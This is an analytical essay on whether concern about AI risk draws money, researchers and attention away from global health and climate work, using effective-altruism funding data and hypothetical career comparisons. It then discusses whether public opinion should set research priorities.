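This evidence is weaker than the experiments on worry because it consists of arguments and examples, not measured changes in coverage or legislative time. No more than 1 percent of answers to Gallup's open question fell under technology between March and September 2026, so AI can hardly have pushed poverty or climate change off the list of problems Americans name. Trippenbach and colleagues likewise conclude that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. Legislators and journalists may still have shifted their attention more than the public did.

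### Money

Effective altruists offer the best test of whether AI risk takes money from other causes, because they openly compare AI with global health and publish many of their figures. Moore (2026) estimates in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* that more than 70 organisations in their network moved about $1.2 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025. The share that went to reducing global catastrophic risks, including those from AI and pandemics, rose from about 20 percent to about 30 percent.

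All other causes' share of the money fell from about 80 percent to 70 percent, but the total grew from $1.2 billion to $2 billion. The amount they received therefore rose by about $440 million, from $960 million to $1.4 billion. A falling share matters to a charity that compares itself with others, but a malaria programme can buy more nets only if the sum it receives rises.

Coefficient Giving accounts for about half of the total, and the change is clearest in its budget.

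| Coefficient Giving's money ($ million) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | About 650 | About 1,000 | About 2,000 expected |
| AI safety, security and building up the field | 168 | 351 | Over 1,000 expected |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | Over 150 so far |
| GiveWell's recommendations | 100 | 100 | 1,000 allocated |

The first row uses Moore's estimates for 2024 and 2025. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) gives the figure for 2026. The AI and biosecurity figures come from Coefficient Giving, and GiveWell's share for 2024 and 2025 comes from its *Metrics Report 2025*. The amounts for 2026 add up to more than the expected total, perhaps because Coefficient Giving won't pay out all its commitments that year.

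In 2025 AI's share of this budget rose from about 26 to 35 percent. The share for GiveWell's recommendations fell from about 15 to 10 percent, but the amount stayed at $100 million, so the change in shares does not show that AI took money from programs such as bed nets. A year later the same funder increased its allocation for GiveWell's recommendations tenfold, to about half of its expected giving.

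Coefficient Giving shifted towards catastrophic risks in 2025, but other donors did not. Without its grants, the share for global health in Moore's figures rose from about 60 to 70 percent, and the share for catastrophic risks fell from about 20 to 10 percent. The total grew from roughly $550 million to $1 billion, so money for health roughly doubled while money for catastrophic risks stayed at around $100 million. These numbers are rough because Moore rounded the shares and used an AI model to help sort the grants, but they are consistent with GiveWell's accounts. GiveWell raised $516 million from donors other than Coefficient Giving in 2025, up from about $315 million in 2024.

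### When health money did fall

Real displacement is more plausible between 2022 and 2024, when the amount GiveWell raised fell, not only its share of funding. GiveWell raised over $600 million in 2022 and then expected its income to level off because Coefficient Giving planned to give it less. In 2024, GiveWell raised $415 million.

AI may have been part of the reason. Moore puts Coefficient Giving's total at around $650 million a year throughout this period, so the money it withheld from GiveWell presumably went elsewhere, but that could have been to other health programmes or to farm animals. Figures in a reader's comment on Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* suggest that grants for global health fell by 9 percent across the network between 2022 and 2024, while grants for long-term and existential risks fell by 13 percent. If that is right, health did not lose out to AI in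 those years.

Such trends can easily mislead when the data are incomplete. Jacco's analysis first reported that a "squeeze" on global health to support AI appeared to be taking effect in 2025. It estimated GiveWell's funding for the year by doubling the grants in GiveWell's database up to June, and the database for Coefficient Giving may have lacked up to half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks. Jacco withdrew some of the conclusions after readers supplied more data. The fuller figures showed GiveWell's funding holding steady while the total grew, so again only its share fell.

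### Why both budgets grew in 2026

Coefficient Giving's reasons for the surge make it look less likely that AI risk is simply taking money from other causes. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives as the main reason that Coefficient Giving expects much more money in future from its main funder and others, so it would rather save lives now while doing so is still cheap. Much of that future money depends on "extremely volatile assets". Smith reports that new donations should come mainly from share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI, so some of the money for bed nets may come from the AI boom.

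Its second reason is that if AI safely transforms the economy within a few years, the world could become so much richer that it needs less aid. A dollar for malaria would then be more valuable today than in ten years. For this funder, expecting this change sooner is a reason to spend health money sooner, which could reduce its health spending in later years because the fund would have less left.

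The organisation has also begun to combine the two causes. In June 2026 it offered $10–30 million for work on how advanced AI will affect health in poorer countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) states that the money is not for building new AI health tools. When Coefficient Giving invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it now plans to donate any shares it receives to the Against Malaria Foundation.

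Funding AI risk still has an opportunity cost. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger says that nearly every fund has a larger budget in 2026 but that "some zero-sum budget decisions" remain. Some effective altruists complain instead that other causes take money from AI risk. In *Eric Dalva’s quick takes*, Dalva argues that the $1 billion for GiveWell was a mistake because donations to AI, biosecurity and several other areas would do more good over ten years.

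The network is also a small part of global health philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, its largest funder, was about a tenth the size of the Gates Foundation in 2025, Berger told Smith. Most health philanthropy would therefore continue even if the whole network moved to AI. But at $5,000 per life saved, moving even $100 million away from GiveWell's programmes would mean about 20,000 more deaths.

### People

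People may be harder to share between causes than money, because a funder can double its budget in a year, while the supply of experienced researchers can't grow that fast. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AI in 2025. Whether this takes people from other causes depends on what its readers would have done otherwise. Global health loses a researcher when a doctor gives up malaria research for AI policy, but an engineer who leaves an advertising company wasn't working on any of these causes.

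Some signs suggest that AI safety draws mostly on the technology industry. Berger recalls that MATS, one of the field's main training programmes, started as a way to prepare software engineers for safety careers. He also says that some of the people his organisation tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at AI companies. Meanwhile, GiveWell's research team grew from 38 to 79 people in two years, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Competition from AI may have slowed that growth but did not prevent it.

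### What would show real displacement

Health budgets can rise even if AI risk draws money away from them, because the AI boom enriches donors who care about both causes. Health grants might have grown even more if those donors had never heard of AI risk. To test this, researchers would need to compare similar groups or periods in which people differed mainly in how much they had heard or cared about AI.

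To test whether worry about AI displaces concern for other causes, researchers could repeat the Zurich experiments but ask participants to divide a real donation between malaria, climate change and AI. If people who had read about extinction gave less to malaria than the control group, that would be displacement. To test whether AI draws attention away from health and climate, researchers could count news stories and committee hearings on those subjects before and after a sudden event such as the Hugging Face breach. A decline that lasted for months would be serious, though a brief dip would mean little.

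A funder's minimum standard for grants is a better guide than its total spending to whether AI is taking money from other causes. Until 2026, Coefficient Giving required its health grants to buy a year of healthy life for about $50, and it has since relaxed this to about $100. GiveWell lowered its standard from 8 to 6 times its benchmark. Both now fund health programmes they would previously have rejected, whereas one would expect stricter standards if AI were taking money from health. However, Coefficient Giving had already used the $100 standard in 2022 and 2023, so it must have tightened it in between. That tightening is the best hint that AI took money from health earlier, although a shortage of money would have had the same effect.

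GiveWell's donors could provide another test. More than 35,000 people gave through it in 2025, and some of them will start giving to AI safety as well. If those donors then cut their gifts to malaria programmes more than similar donors who don't give to AI safety, some of the money for AI safety is coming from malaria programmes.

A fall in the value of AI companies would put the most pressure on these budgets. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says that the new money it expects could be low or zero. In that case, Coefficient Giving would have to choose between commitments it can now increase together. If it protected its AI grants and cut funding for bed nets by more than its income fell, that would be strong evidence for the complaint that AI risk takes money from work on global poverty.

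## Where one more researcher makes the most difference

The most important problem in the world can still be the wrong one for a particular person to work on. One more researcher adds little if an equally good candidate would have taken the post, or if the field mainly lacks something other than staff. For example, a malaria programme that has run out of nets needs money more than it needs a programmer.

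### What happens if you turn the job down

When 80,000 Hours began, one of its main ideas was replaceability. Suppose a surgeon performs 100 operations that each save a life. She seems to save 100 people, but if she hadn't taken the job, another surgeon might have saved most of them. One of the organisation's founders, Todd (2015), in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, later gave the idea less weight, because skilled posts often stay empty when the best candidate says no. The other candidate will also do some good elsewhere. Putting these together:

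**Difference made = your results − chance that someone else fills the post × (their results in the post − their results elsewhere)**

The table applies this to the surgeon, with hypothetical numbers.

| What happens if she turns the job down | Lives she adds by taking it |
|---|---|
| Another surgeon takes it and saves 90 people, but would have saved nobody elsewhere | 10 |
| The same surgeon takes it with a 50% chance, and otherwise the post stays empty | 55 |
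| The chance is still 50%, but the other surgeon would have saved 60 people elsewhere | 85 |

80,000 Hours used replaceability mainly to show that the good someone does directly in a job can exceed the difference they actually make, and to argue for "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. It says it always thought the importance of replaceability was highly uncertain and varied from case to case.

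The number of applicants is a poor guide to how replaceable someone is, because few of them may be suitable. GiveWell's job advertisement *Senior Recruiter, Research* says that fewer than one in 1,000 candidates for its senior research posts get an offer. It adds that such people are hard to find and that the hiring process may be losing good candidates. Applicant numbers also vary widely between posts. In *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, a discussion among effective altruists, one commenter recalled about 500 applicants for an adviser's job but expected many other useful posts to attract hardly any from the same community.

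### Global health lacks money and delivery

Health programmes in poor countries are losing funding quickly. OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections* (2026) forecasts that donor governments' direct aid for health will fall by 29 to 46 percent, or $5 billion to $8 billion, between 2024 and 2026. It forecasts a 60 percent fall in funding for malaria control and a 57 percent fall for tuberculosis, and major donors plan further cuts until at least 2028. Think Global Health (2025), using a separate count, reported that health aid fell by 21 percent between 2024 and 2025, mostly because American funding dropped by 67 percent.

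Good programmes are short of money. GiveWell estimates that lowering its standard for grants in 2026 may let it fund about $90 million of work it would otherwise have turned down, and still expects funding needs to exceed what it can raise.

But funders need researchers to decide where the money goes. GiveWell (2026) says it had 85 research staff by September. It expects to grant around $1 billion this year, or about $12 million per researcher. If one more researcher made $12 million of grants 5 percent more effective, that would be worth $600,000 in extra donations, enough to save about 120 lives at $5,000 each. The 5 percent is a guess, and an eighty-sixth researcher probably adds less than the average one. Even so, a good researcher at a large funder could save many more lives than most engineers could by donating. GiveWell says its typical recruits have a master's degree or doctorate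 in a quantitative field and a few years' experience, so some machine-learning researchers might qualify.

Delivery also limits what health programs can achieve. GiveWell says that national health systems need to get ready for more money, and its staff are studying why children miss vaccinations and why clinics run out of essential medicines. Managers and logistics specialists may be more useful here than programmers.

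Applied AI projects in health often lack real data and a route into daily use. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a review of more than 500 clinical AI studies, of which nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5 percent used real clinical data. At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, the problems were slow software and staff who often ignored good advice, and an engineer can't fix either by raising a model's exam score. Africa also has relatively few AI professors because of a "brain drain", according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026), so a specialist who goes there to teach might do more good than one who sends software from abroad.

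### Climate work has several bottlenecks

Most climate finance pays for physical things like power plants, so a shortage of programmers probably isn't the main constraint. Governments decide whether to tax emissions or approve a power line, and a better forecast won't change those decisions. Adoption is another obstacle, since the International Energy Agency saw no sign that industry was on course to adopt even existing uses of AI that would cut emissions.

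India's monsoon forecasts are an example of where technical people can make a difference. The AI weather models already existed, so the team behind the forecasts contributed mainly by working out what farmers needed to know and testing the models against that. The forecasts still reached farmers only because the agriculture ministry sent them.

David Rolnick and his colleagues blamed academic incentives for how few researchers work on such problems. If they are right, a researcher with a secure post has an advantage in climate work, because she can risk doing work that reviewers at the main conferences don't reward.

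### AI safety lacks supervisors

AI safety organisations are short of people who can supervise others. MATS Research, which trains people for the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said that many talented juniors are entering the field, but that each senior researcher can mentor only a few before quality suffers. Organisations therefore hire people who need almost no supervision, which makes it hard for juniors to get the experience they need. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on the subject, found the same shortage. Employers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* wanted people who could lead work independently from the start.

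The finding that juniors are plentiful is more believable coming from MATS, since it trains them. However, this evidence comes largely from employers, who nearly always prefer experienced staff, and some employers may have spoken to more than one of these researchers.

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reported that, outside technical research, leaders of safety organisations struggled to find chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and Europeans who know about AI. Several thought one to three years of relevant experience and a short course could be enough for non-technical posts. A civil servant might therefore add more to AI safety than another machine-learning graduate.

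This also helps explain why employers who say the field needs people reject strong candidates. Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, wrote in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* that applicants often have great credentials but don't quite fit posts that require detailed knowledge of the field. Vacancies are fairly common. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers three years of advertisements in AI safety and security on that board, or about 100 a month.

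Access to models and computing power limits what people outside AI companies can do. MATS found that nobody outside the company that runs a commercial model can properly study how to build safeguards into it, and companies mostly give that work to engineers they already employ. Few universities can afford the data, hardware and computing that modern AI research requires, as Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*.

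### Whether talented people can simply retrain

A researcher's starting field matters because changing subject usually reduces the impact of their work. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that scientists' new work has less impact the further they move from their previous work. This held across fields, career stages and levels of productivity, and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some moves clearly work, though, since GiveWell's successful researchers include medical doctors, neuroscientists and primate biologists.

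An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the study paid too little attention to the benefits of changing subject. Other causes, such as the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer, might also explain part of the pattern. Academic impact also doesn't measure how much good research does. A computer-vision researcher whose first paper on tuberculosis gets few citations may still help more patients than she did with a highly cited paper on recognising cats.

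Experienced professionals can also find it hard to move into AI safety. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, policy and law called this the most complicated career change they had made. The sample is tiny, but the finding fits what employers say about needing people who already know the field.

Machine-learning skills probably transfer fairly well, since similar techniques can find tumours in X-rays and methane leaks in satellite images. But researchers who switch fields would still have to learn the local details of where people will use their software, such as the shorthand doctors use in a Nairobi clinic. They can only learn these by taking up the time of someone who already knows them, just as a junior safety researcher takes up a supervisor's time.

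### The pull of industry

Most American AI researchers work outside universities. Akcigit and colleagues linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to government employment records and found that 68 percent worked in industry by 2019, up from 48 percent in 2001. "Industry" here means every employer except universities and colleges, so it includes some people at hospitals and non-profits.

| Annual earnings of AI researchers (2015 dollars) | Industry | Universities |
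|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent, 2001 | $595,000 | $301,000 |
| Top 1 percent, 2021 | $1.94 million | $392,000 |
| Average man, 2011–2021 | $158,000 | $93,000 |
| Average woman, 2011–2021 | $113,000 | $77,000 |

By 2021 the best-paid researchers earned about five times as much in industry as in universities, but the average researcher earned 1.5 to 1.7 times as much. Those who moved to industry earned 63 percent more than similar researchers who moved between universities. Three years after the move they were publishing 64 percent fewer papers, and about 70 percent stayed in industry over the following five years. The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and leave out unexercised stock options, so the gap at the top may now be wider.

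New graduates also mostly choose industry. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows that 63 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024 and 32 percent went into academia. According to the report, all the growth in the number of new PhDs since 2022 went to academia, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that industry's share stayed flat.

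Most of the people either cause might recruit are therefore probably in commercial AI, so both fields could grow at once if they had the posts, salaries and supervisors. This also makes it easier to argue for moving. Someone recruiting an advertising engineer to work on malaria has to show that malaria matters more than better advertising, not that it matters more than AI safety.

### Three people with a choice to make

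The following cases compare options by expected lives saved. They assume, as in an earlier illustrative calculation, that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and that $1 billion of safety work cuts this risk by a thousandth. If a safety researcher costs $200,000 a year, each one then saves about 16 lives a year. The other numbers are also hypothetical, except for the cost of malaria medicine.

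Ruth is a senior safety researcher who could join a malaria forecasting team, where she would save 20 lives a year as a newcomer. Her own safety research saves 16. She also supervises four juniors who would each get half a year's less work done without her, which adds 33 lives and brings her total to 49. Her employer could replace her only by taking a supervisor from another safety team, so the field would lose all 49 if she left, and she should stay. If she supervised nobody, she would save more lives by moving to malaria forecasting. The same would be true if she put the risk of catastrophe below about 0.4 percent, because the estimate of 49 lives falls in proportion to the risk.

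Anton is finishing a doctorate in computer vision. He has two three-year job offers, one from a project that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis and one from an AI safety organisation. If clinics adopt the screening software, it will save 600 lives. Anton thinks he would raise the chance of adoption from 20 to 30 percent, an expected gain of 60 lives. His three years of safety research would save 49 lives, but the runner-up for that post would do 90 percent as well and would otherwise go into advertising. Anton would therefore save only about 5 more lives than the runner-up by taking the safety job.

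The screening job is much better on these numbers, provided that someone treats the patients it finds. Detecting tuberculosis with software doesn't save lives in a district that has run out of drugs, and aid for the disease is falling by more than half. If Anton would raise the chance of success by less than about 0.8 percentage points, he should choose safety. Before accepting the screening job, he should ask which clinics have agreed to use the software and who will pay for treatment.

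Joyce builds shopping features for a chatbot at an AI company. She assumes the company could easily replace her, so her work there makes little difference. She gives $100,000 a year to malaria medicine, which saves 25 lives at $4,000 each. A malaria charity has offered her a job where she would save 20 lives a year, but she couldn't afford to donate on its salary. She does more good by staying, but if she gives less than $80,000 a year, she should take the charity's offer.

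She could also move to a safety engineering job at her company, an option outsiders usually lack because AI companies fill many of these jobs from their own staff. If a colleague would otherwise have done the job three-quarters as well, she would save about 4 more lives a year and keep her salary. Her most doubtful assumption is that her present work is harmless. If it helps the company build dangerous systems sooner, leaving could do good that these numbers don't include, but only if the company would struggle to replace her.

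### When AI does part of the research

AI systems that do research tasks change which people a field needs. Suppose a health project takes ten months, six for analysis and four for a trial in clinics. An extra analyst who halves the analysis time shortens the project by 30 percent, and an extra field manager who halves the trial time shortens it by 20 percent. If AI cuts the analysis to one month, the project takes five months, and the analyst would then shorten it by 10 percent and the field manager by 40 percent.

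Much health and climate work is like the trial. Nurses still have to see patients, and engineers still have to build and test new batteries. Automation should therefore make people who can run trials or get a tool into clinics more valuable relative to people who write code. It could also make money scarcer, because faster research would produce more projects worth funding.

More of AI safety research happens on computers than research on poverty, health or climate, so AI can take over more of it. The people MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people who can choose good research questions. They said senior engineers already get more out of AI tools than juniors do, because senior engineers notice badly designed code that juniors tend to accept. Safety researchers also have a particular reason to check the results themselves,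 since the AI doing the work may be the kind of system they are trying to make safe.

These are employers' predictions, and MATS says it didn't specifically assess how well its 2024 report had held up. If the predictions are right, students face a problem, because people learn judgement in the junior jobs that AI is taking over. An organisation that stops hiring juniors may save money now and have too few supervisors in five years. A student who can't get a junior research post may do better to start in a hospital, a ministry or an engineering team, and bring that experience to one of these fields later.

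## Whether public opinion should set research priorities

Anton, the doctoral student choosing between tuberculosis screening and AI safety, compared his job offers by the lives he expected to save, without considering what other people wanted him to do. Suppose he then reads that 73 percent of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Whether the poll should affect his choice depends on what he uses it for.

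### Facts, values and mandates

Anton could use the poll as evidence about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is, or about values, meaning which harms people most want to avoid and which benefits they most want. Or he could treat it as a mandate, which would give him a reason to do what people want even if he thinks they are mistaken.

Crowds are sometimes good judges of fact. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out why in 1785. If 10,001 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 51 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each person's chance drops to 49 percent, that figure falls to about 2 percent. A large crowd therefore helps only if its members know something about the question and don't all make the same mistake.

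Opinions about an AI catastrophe probably fail both conditions. Most people have heard about it from the same headlines and films, and nobody has a record of judging such risks correctly. Even surveys of AI researchers are weak evidence about these risks. Ananya Karanam of the UCL team writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team valued the answers for what they showed about researchers' perceptions of risk. Polls are more useful for facts that people know from their own lives, such as whether a scammer has cheated them with a cloned voice.

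Polls are much better evidence about values, because people are the best authority on what they care about. If most people say they hope for medical advances and want independent safety standards, an expert can't tell them they are wrong about what they want. But Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that question wording still affects the answers.

Survey questions reveal more about people's values when they involve a trade-off. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary AI rules and asked which they preferred. The rules differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. People chose rules that put safety first about 56 percent of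 the time and rules that put innovation first about 44 percent. That 12-point gap was roughly four times the gaps on the other two choices. This is good evidence that people value safety, but the questions were about regulation, so the results don't show what people want researchers to study.

A poll gives a far weaker mandate than an election. Voters know the result will bind them, and they can remove a government that ignores them. In a poll, the pollster chooses the questions, and respondents lose nothing by asking for more of everything. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), which criticises the use of surveys as a form of public participation in AI, points out that participants in its own pilot survey had no part in analysing the answers, even those to open questions.

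### Polanyi's case for letting scientists choose

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in "The Republic of Science" (1962) that scientists should choose their own problems. He compared science to a huge jigsaw puzzle with many helpers. If a director told each helper what to do, the group could work only as fast as the director could think. If they worked in sight of one another, each could see when someone fitted a piece and look for the next step it made possible.

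Polanyi thought funders should move money to the fields where a little more would achieve the most, rather than giving every scientist whatever they asked for. Funders should judge this by the common standard that emerges because each scientist can assess work in neighbouring fields, so their judgements overlap. This is the same marginal reasoning used to compare causes, except that Polanyi measured progress in science instead of lives saved.

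The main objection to letting scientists set research priorities is that the public pays for much research and lives with the results, but the problems scientists find important may not be the ones that matter most to other people. David Rolnick, for example, has complained that reviewers at AI conferences prefer better benchmark scores to work on real problems.

Polanyi replied that nobody can steer science towards useful results, because nobody can foresee them. In January 1945, he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, though the United States exploded the first atomic bomb a few months later.

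The story supports Polanyi on basic research, since Einstein wasn't trying to build a weapon. But by 1945 the American government had spent years directing thousands of scientists to build one, and they succeeded. Directing research works better once researchers understand the basic science. Malaria medicine and much of applied AI are at that stage, but some problems in AI safety, such as how to control systems far more capable than people, may not be.

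Polanyi also assumed that scientists are free to choose what they work on, but many AI researchers doubt that this is true of their field. O'Donovan and colleagues report that a majority of respondents to the UCL survey thought the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research.

### Kitcher's case for informed deliberation

The philosopher Philip Kitcher wanted the public to have more influence, but not through polls. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he rejected simple majority rule over research as "vulgar democracy", because people may not know what research can achieve. He proposed an ideal he called well-ordered science, based on an imaginary conversation:

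1. Representatives of people with different outlooks begin with what each group wants.
2. They learn what science has found and might find, hear what the others need, and revise their wishes.
3. They list the results they would like research to achieve and how much each one matters.
4. Experts estimate how likely each line of research is to achieve them.
5. The representatives agree on a budget, or vote if they can't agree.

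In Kitcher's scheme, the deliberators who choose research priorities also set moral limits on how scientists may carry out the work. Science is well ordered if its actual agenda matches the one this deliberation would produce. The public supplies the values and experts supply the probabilities, so a majority's fear alone couldn't raise the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe.

Because the conversation is imaginary, anyone can claim that it would support them. A malaria researcher and an AI safety researcher could both sincerely believe that well-informed citizens would fund their field first. Kitcher can answer that the ideal still identifies clear failures. For example, parents in Nigeria would never agree to an agenda that ignored the diseases most likely to kill their children. In less obvious cases, researchers can hold real discussions and see what people conclude.

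### What happens when people hear the arguments first

A deliberative poll is one way to hold such a discussion. The organisers bring together a random sample of people, give them briefing materials, let them discuss the issue, and measure their views before and after. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll on AI regulation that Stanford University held in October 2025. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 people. Participants considered proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, including in work, healthcare and housing.

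The control groups help separate the effect of deliberation from that of the news, but the groups are small. If the lab compared only the final answers of participants and controls, a difference of up to about 9 points in the national groups, or about 18 in Colorado, could be due to chance.

A larger exercise with Meta involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Science and Technology*. It measured their views on the future of AI chatbots before and after deliberation. Deliberative polls can make people more optimistic about AI, but neither of these exercises was about research budgets, so they can't show whether informed citizens would change the priority they give to AI safety, malaria or climate change.

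An event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 had the opposite effect on people's optimism. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys before and after.

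Kestin and Soares twice asked people for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. The median somewhat exaggerates the change, because 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times and the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. People new to the subject changed their answers most.

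| How much people knew beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it the same | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The share of the audience who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 percent. Agreement had little room to rise because these people had chosen to attend a talk about extinction. Only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey.

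The study had no control group, and people who had just heard Soares may have felt pressure to agree with him. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the paper, although they acknowledge most of its limits. Nobody asked the audience to rank AI against poverty or climate change, or checked whether their views lasted.

Despite its faults, the study illustrates a problem for Kitcher. His representatives need someone to teach them the science, and an hour with one speaker may be enough to change a newcomer's mind. A session led by Arvind Narayanan, who thinks AI will change society slowly, might have lowered the same people's estimates. Organisers can reduce the problem by inviting experts who disagree, but they still have to choose which ones.

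### What AI researchers think of the public

AI researchers seem to want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, which roughly means in how society uses AI more than in what researchers build. Researchers also tend to attribute people's doubts about a technology to ignorance of it, a view known as the "deficit model" of the public.

When UCL asked researchers for their biggest worry about AI, 5.4 percent of answers were about people misunderstanding AI and 0.1 percent, or about four answers, were about a lack of public involvement. Researchers may still support involvement, since the question only captured what came to mind first. *How to build the AI-enabled society that different members of the public want* reports that Public Voices in AI, the project that included the UCL survey, found an "enormous appetite" for involving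 the public among researchers and developers when it presented its results. But researchers who want to hear about such a project are probably more sympathetic to the idea than most.

The deficit model confuses facts with values. A patient who doesn't know how a diagnostic model works can still have good reason not to want her records used to train it. Ignorance also doesn't seem to be the main reason people distrust scientists. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) describes a survey of 4,262 British adults, which found that trust depends less on judgements about scientists' expertise than on whether people feel scientists are "on the side of people like them". Explaining the technology better won't help much if people doubt that it is meant to benefit them.

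### Public money, company money and a private career

The public has the strongest claim over research that its taxes pay for. In a July poll of 4,173 people in Britain, 69 percent said it was important for the government to invest in research and development, which costs about £20 billion a year. But Times Higher Education's *Distrust in institutions doesn’t extend to science or universities* reports that the Campaign for Science and Engineering, which commissioned the poll, called this support "shallow". Only 51 percent felt that such research immediately benefited them or their families, and 74 percent knew hardly anything or nothing about the work in their area.

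People who know little about research can't sensibly choose between two vaccine projects, but they can say how much they care about health compared with defence. A reasonable compromise is to follow Kitcher on the broad aims of public research and Polanyi on individual projects. Citizens and their representatives would decide how much to spend on health, climate and AI safety, and scientists would decide which ideas to pursue. The compromise is hardest to apply to AI safety, because how much funding the field deserves depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. Citizens can't work that out from their values, and experts disagree about it.

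Companies answer to their owners and customers, so a poll doesn't entitle the public to direct their research budgets. Polanyi's argument can't be used to defend those budgets, though, because company scientists often work on problems their employers choose. The public has a better claim to limit the risks that companies impose on people who never agreed to them, and it can do so through law. Two-thirds of the researchers in the UCL survey agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects in the world.

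Some companies consult the public voluntarily. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has run a forum on AI agents with several companies and said more would join in 2026. Such forums may help companies learn what people value, but companies can ignore the results. *Going public* (2023) found very little research on the role of public participation in commercial AI laboratories. Companies have a reason to listen, because many people lack high trust in their scientists. Only 34 percent of the British adults in Research Agenda's report had high trust in scientists who work for private companies, compared with 54 percent for climate scientists.

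Anton is entitled to choose his own career, though he can still learn from polls. He might find that patients distrust a screening tool and may refuse it, or that safety standards have strong support, which would make a job in AI policy more promising. But if every researcher followed public opinion, they would crowd into popular fields and neglected fields would stay neglected.

### Whose opinion counts

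Most polls about AI come from rich countries, while malaria, extreme poverty and much of the harm from climate change fall mainly on people elsewhere. An American poll may be a fair guide to how Congress should spend American taxes, but it can't show how people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, who could also be killed by an AI catastrophe, would weigh bed nets against AI safety.

Opinion differs between countries. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for safety over innovation was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and more modest in India. In China it was small enough to be due to chance. They suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth driven by technology. Someone who can't afford a doctor has more to gain from a cheap diagnostic tool, and may reasonably accept more risk to get it.

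Even this survey leaves out the poorest countries. Its samples matched each country's population by age, gender and education, but that doesn't guarantee they included enough poor farmers or people without internet access. Within countries, people with high incomes, university degrees and professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety than everyone else, and they are also the most likely to sit on funding committees.

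In a later book, *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), Kitcher extended his imaginary conversation to include all human points of view. That would give far more weight to people in poor countries, who greatly outnumber Americans and Europeans. It would also be hard to do. Interviewing people in remote villages is expensive, and even a perfect poll of adults would leave out children under five, who account for most malaria deaths, and people not yet born, who will live with most of the warming from today's emissions.
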